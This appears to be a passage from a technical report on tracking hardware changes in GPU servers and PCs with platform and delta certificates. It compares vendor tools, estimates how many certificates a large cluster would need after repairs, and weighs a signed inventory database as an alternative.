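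When Intel's Windows tool compares a server with its factory snapshot, a changed or missing part causes a failure, but an added part causes only a warning. An intruder who added a drive would therefore trigger a less serious alert than a technician who replaced a faulty memory module. By default, the tool does not check network cards. The Linux tool can list NVIDIA GPUs, but only after the owner installs NVIDIA's driver, which supplies the list.

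Lenovo builds its Build Assure program on Intel's service and gives more detail about deltas. The WRITEDELTAFILE command, described in Lenovo's *Using Intel® Verify Utility Commands (CLI version)*, compares the platform certificate and any earlier delta certificates with the machine, then writes a file listing the parts added, modified or removed. It writes nothing if no part has changed or if the certificate belongs to another machine. The tool has options for collecting server data, so Lenovo seems to intend it for servers as well as PCs.

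The resulting file still needs a signature before it is a finished certificate. According to Lenovo's *Running the Intel® Auto Verify Tool (GUI version)*, customers can download signed delta certificate data from the Build Assure website, so someone signs deltas for at least some machines. Lenovo does not explain in either guide who approves the change or whether its field engineers request a delta after a repair.

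The software would list an intruder's G13 the same way as an approved card, so somebody still has to compare the file with a repair order before signing.

A delta certificate may not be enough for a motherboard replacement on a Lenovo server. Lenovo Press' *Introduction to Intel Transparent Supply Chain on Lenovo ThinkSystem Servers* describes a TPM soldered to the motherboard, so replacing the board also replaces the TPM and would require a new platform certificate under version 1.1.

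Anyone buying Supermicro servers or NVIDIA's own systems should ask which parts the factory certificate lists and who will sign a new record after a repair. The purchase contract should include the answers, because the buyer has little leverage once the servers are running.

### PCs and a small integrator

A manufacturer may have different rules for its PCs and its servers. Dell's *How to Get Support for Secured Component Verification*, a PC support page from May 2026, says that the product does not support component changes and that changing any internal part will cause a certificate error. Dell stores the certificate on the PC's drive, so replacing the drive would also remove the certificate.

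In the cloud version, Dell keeps the certificate instead. According to Dell's *What is Secured Component Verification on Cloud and on Device*, that service lasts 30 days after delivery, or less if the hardware or its settings change before then. This is long enough to inspect a delivery, but not to track repairs over the life of a machine.

HP Inc. uses version 1.1 of the profile for its PCs. HP's PowerShell tool has commands that compare a PC's memory, drives, graphics card and other parts with the PC's certificate and check whether HP has revoked that certificate. The tool looks for a file with "BASE" in its name, which suggests that HP allowed for delta certificates.

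Puget Systems, a small US manufacturer of custom computers, creates a separate certificate authority for every machine. According to its *Component Integrity Certificate*, each authority has its own private key, and the customer needs the authority's public certificate to check the machine's platform certificate. If a thief steals one of these keys, the damage should be limited to one machine.

An owner of 500 machines needs 500 public certificates and a reliable record of which machine each belongs to. Puget Systems provides an archive that links these certificates to serial numbers, but the customer has to be sure that the archive is authentic. Puget's service confirms that a machine still has its factory configuration, so a repair would create the same problem as at Dell. To sign a delta certificate with the original authority, Puget would have to protect each machine's private key for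 years.

### Estimating the number of certificates

If each replaced part needs one certificate, the volume is

certificates per day = parts in service × yearly replacement rate ÷ 365.

The rate must count physical replacements, not interrupted jobs. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta counted interruptions during 54 days of training on 16,384 GPUs. It attributed 148 of them to faulty GPUs and 72 to the GPUs' memory. If all 220 had led to a new card, the yearly rate would have been

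(220 ÷ 16,384) × (365 ÷ 54) ≈ 9 percent.

But a reset can clear some faults without a new part, and one bad card can interrupt several jobs before anyone replaces it. A technician may also replace a card that never interrupted a job. The figure is therefore only a rough historical comparison, and newer GPUs may fail at a different rate.

For a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, the following calculation uses yearly replacement rates of 2 and 10 percent. Both are assumptions, not measurements, and an owner should substitute a rate from its own repair records:

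- **Low:** 100,000 × 0.02 ÷ 365 ≈ 5.5 certificates per day.
- **High:** 100,000 × 0.10 ÷ 365 ≈ 27.4 certificates per day.

GPUs are only part of the total. If every server is like the example server, the cluster has 12,500 servers, with 400,000 memory modules and 12,500 main boards. The table uses assumed rates for these parts too.

| Part | Number in service | Assumed yearly rate | Certificates per day |
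|---|---|---|---|
| GPU | 100,000 | 2 to 10 percent | 5.5 to 27.4 |
| Memory module | 400,000 | 0.5 to 2 percent | 5.5 to 21.9 |
| Main board | 12,500 | 1 to 5 percent | 0.3 to 1.7 |
| Total | 512,500 | | 11.3 to 51.0 |

Replacement main boards may need new platform certificates instead of delta certificates, depending on where the TPM is. Replacement drives, network cards and power supplies would add to the number of certificates needed.

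A computer can sign a day's 51 certificates in seconds, but a person who spent 15 minutes preparing each one would need almost 13 hours. The average server would receive about two to seven certificates over five years, so most chains would stay fairly short.

But repairs come at an uneven rate. If a manufacturer recalled 2,000 GPUs and the owner replaced them in a week, the owner would need about 286 certificates a day. Firmware updates could cause a larger peak. If each GPU's entry in the component list includes its firmware revision, one update across the cluster would make all 12,500 servers differ from their certificates, and correcting them would take as many deltas as about eight months of repairs at the high rates. The issuer can avoid this by leaving firmware revisions out of the list and having the verifier check firmware through signed measurements.

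### Issuing certificates from repair records

Automation can handle this volume if the software starts from an approved repair order and not from whatever it finds in the server. For the replacement of G5, the process could work like this:

1. The monitoring system reports a fault in G5. The owner approves an order that identifies the server, G5 and a reserved spare, G9.
2. The technician scans both cards during the swap.
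3. The server restarts. Software collects a new inventory and challenges G9 to prove that it holds the expected key.
4. The issuing software compares the inventory with the last declared list and the order.
5. If they agree, the software prepares a delta and sends it to a signing service.
6. The owner's record stores the delta and marks it as the newest certificate for that server.

At step 4, the software should continue only if

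undeclared parts = {G9} and absent parts = {G5}.

If the automated system also finds G13 where G3 should be, it should stop and alert a person. Without this rule, automation would be worse than doing nothing, because it could give an intruder's card a valid certificate within minutes of the swap.

The software should also stop if a part is missing from the inventory, because a GPU may still be starting. Some delays are specific to a manufacturer. Dell warns that its tool will give incorrect data if the management controller has not yet registered a drive's removal. On HPE's two-part servers, the software should wait until the owner has bound the modules.

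The signing key needs more protection than the rest of the system. A hardware security module can prevent someone from copying the key, but an intruder who controls the issuing software could still use the module to sign false delta certificates. The signing service should therefore check the repair order independently. It could also require a person's approval once the number of requests exceeds a daily limit. An owner who expects about 50 requests a day might set the limit at 100 and raise it temporarily during a recall.

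Using several signing keys limits the damage if one is stolen. At the high rates, a single key for the whole cluster would sign about 93,000 certificates in five years. If the owner had ten sites, gave each its own key and changed the keys every year, each key would sign about 1,900, so the owner would have far fewer certificates to review after a theft. Intel already divides its signing in a similar way, with a separate issuing authority for each supplier.

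Smaller companies may prefer to buy this service. Digital Content Protection's *Platform Security Services Overview* (2023) says the standards for certificates and attestation need supporting infrastructure, which the company proposes to provide along with legal and governance arrangements. An outside service can protect the keys, but it still depends on the owner for accurate repair records.

Spare parts need the same attention as installed ones. If a failed GPU takes 30 days to come back from its maker, the owner would have, on average, about 160 cards away for repair at the low rate and 820 at the high rate, and would need a similar number of spares to cover them. If somebody steals or swaps a genuine spare, no server will show a mismatch, because no server's certificate lists that spare yet.

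The owner can challenge each spare in a test machine when it arrives and record its key, purchase order and storage location. The software that issues certificates should then accept a card only if the owner has reserved it for the current repair order. Memory modules have no key, so the owner needs sealed packaging, restricted storage and regular counts for them.

### Tray swaps and offline sites

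Technicians may replace a whole tray of GPUs to get a server running sooner, even if only one card has failed. Suppose the tray holds a baseboard and eight GPUs, and the component list has an entry for each. The server needs only one delta certificate, but that certificate has 18 entries, nine for the removed parts and nine for the added ones. The formula for daily certificates still works, but it understates the number of parts that move.

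The workshop later replaces G5 on the removed tray and returns the tray to stock. The other seven GPUs, all healthy, may then end up in a different server, and an owner who recorded only "tray replaced" would lose track of them. The workshop should list the serial numbers and keys of all eight GPUs before restocking the tray, so that the next repair order can include them.

Some rack systems use trays that are complete servers, each with its own processors and TPM, so the certificate chain stays with the tray. Moving a working tray to another rack doesn't change its component list. If the workshop replaces a GPU, it should issue the delta certificate before the tray leaves, while someone can still compare the new card with the repair order.

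Sites without an internet connection need local copies of the certificates and of the authorities' public keys. Dell offers such sites PCs with the certificates stored on the device. HP's tool can also use locally stored authority certificates, but it checks for revocation online. An offline site would have to bring in revocation lists on removable media and accept that they may be several days old.

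Signing deltas is harder. At the high replacement rate, an offline site with 10,000 GPUs will need about 19 GPU deltas a week. Staff could carry the requests to a connected signing service once a week, but some repairs would then wait longer than the 72-hour limit in the sample policy. A local signing module would be faster, but the site would have to guard another key. It should also regularly send copies of its signed deltas to the owner's central record.

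### Using a signed inventory database instead

An owner could skip delta certificates and keep an ordinary database of the parts in each server. To prevent unnoticed changes, a program could compute a hash of each server's list, combine the hashes in pairs, and repeat until one remains. The owner would sign this last hash every day, so one signature would cover all 12,500 servers.

An outsider could still check a single server without seeing the rest. The owner would provide that server's list and about 14 hashes, which is enough to recompute the signed value. An auditor who keeps each day's signed value can detect if the owner later alters an old list.

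This approach avoids several problems with delta certificates. The latest daily signature shows which list is current, so nobody can pass off an old list as current unless the verifier accepts an old date. If two contractors work on the same server, the database can combine their changes. Correcting a typo takes one new entry, and a lost file does not break a chain. It also costs less because the owner needs a current record of every server anyway.

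The database is weaker evidence for other people because it contains the operator's statements, which a buyer or inspector who distrusts the operator has little reason to accept. With delta certificates, the contractor who installed G9 signs for it, and the record leads back to the manufacturer's certificate for T1. The owner could add contractors' signatures and the factory certificate to the database, but that would be a private version of what the profile already standardizes.

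A standard format is useful only if other people's software can read it. At present, Dell's version 1 tool and HPE's tool check a server against its factory certificate. HIRS can follow a chain of delta certificates, but it is a prototype. Buyers of repaired servers might need special software to check the deltas, just as they would for a private database.

An owner that checks only its own servers is probably better off with a signed database for now. The owner should keep each factory certificate as the starting point and continue to challenge the TPMs and GPUs. Delta certificates are worth the extra work when several companies maintain the servers, the owner expects to sell the servers, or an outside party has to check the repairs.

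The owner can also prepare to switch to delta certificates later. For each repair, the database should record the old and new parts, any device keys, the order number, the approver and the time of the change. If a customer asks for delta certificates, software could then create them from these records. Contractors should sign their records when they make the repair, since a signature added years later would be much weaker evidence of what they installed.
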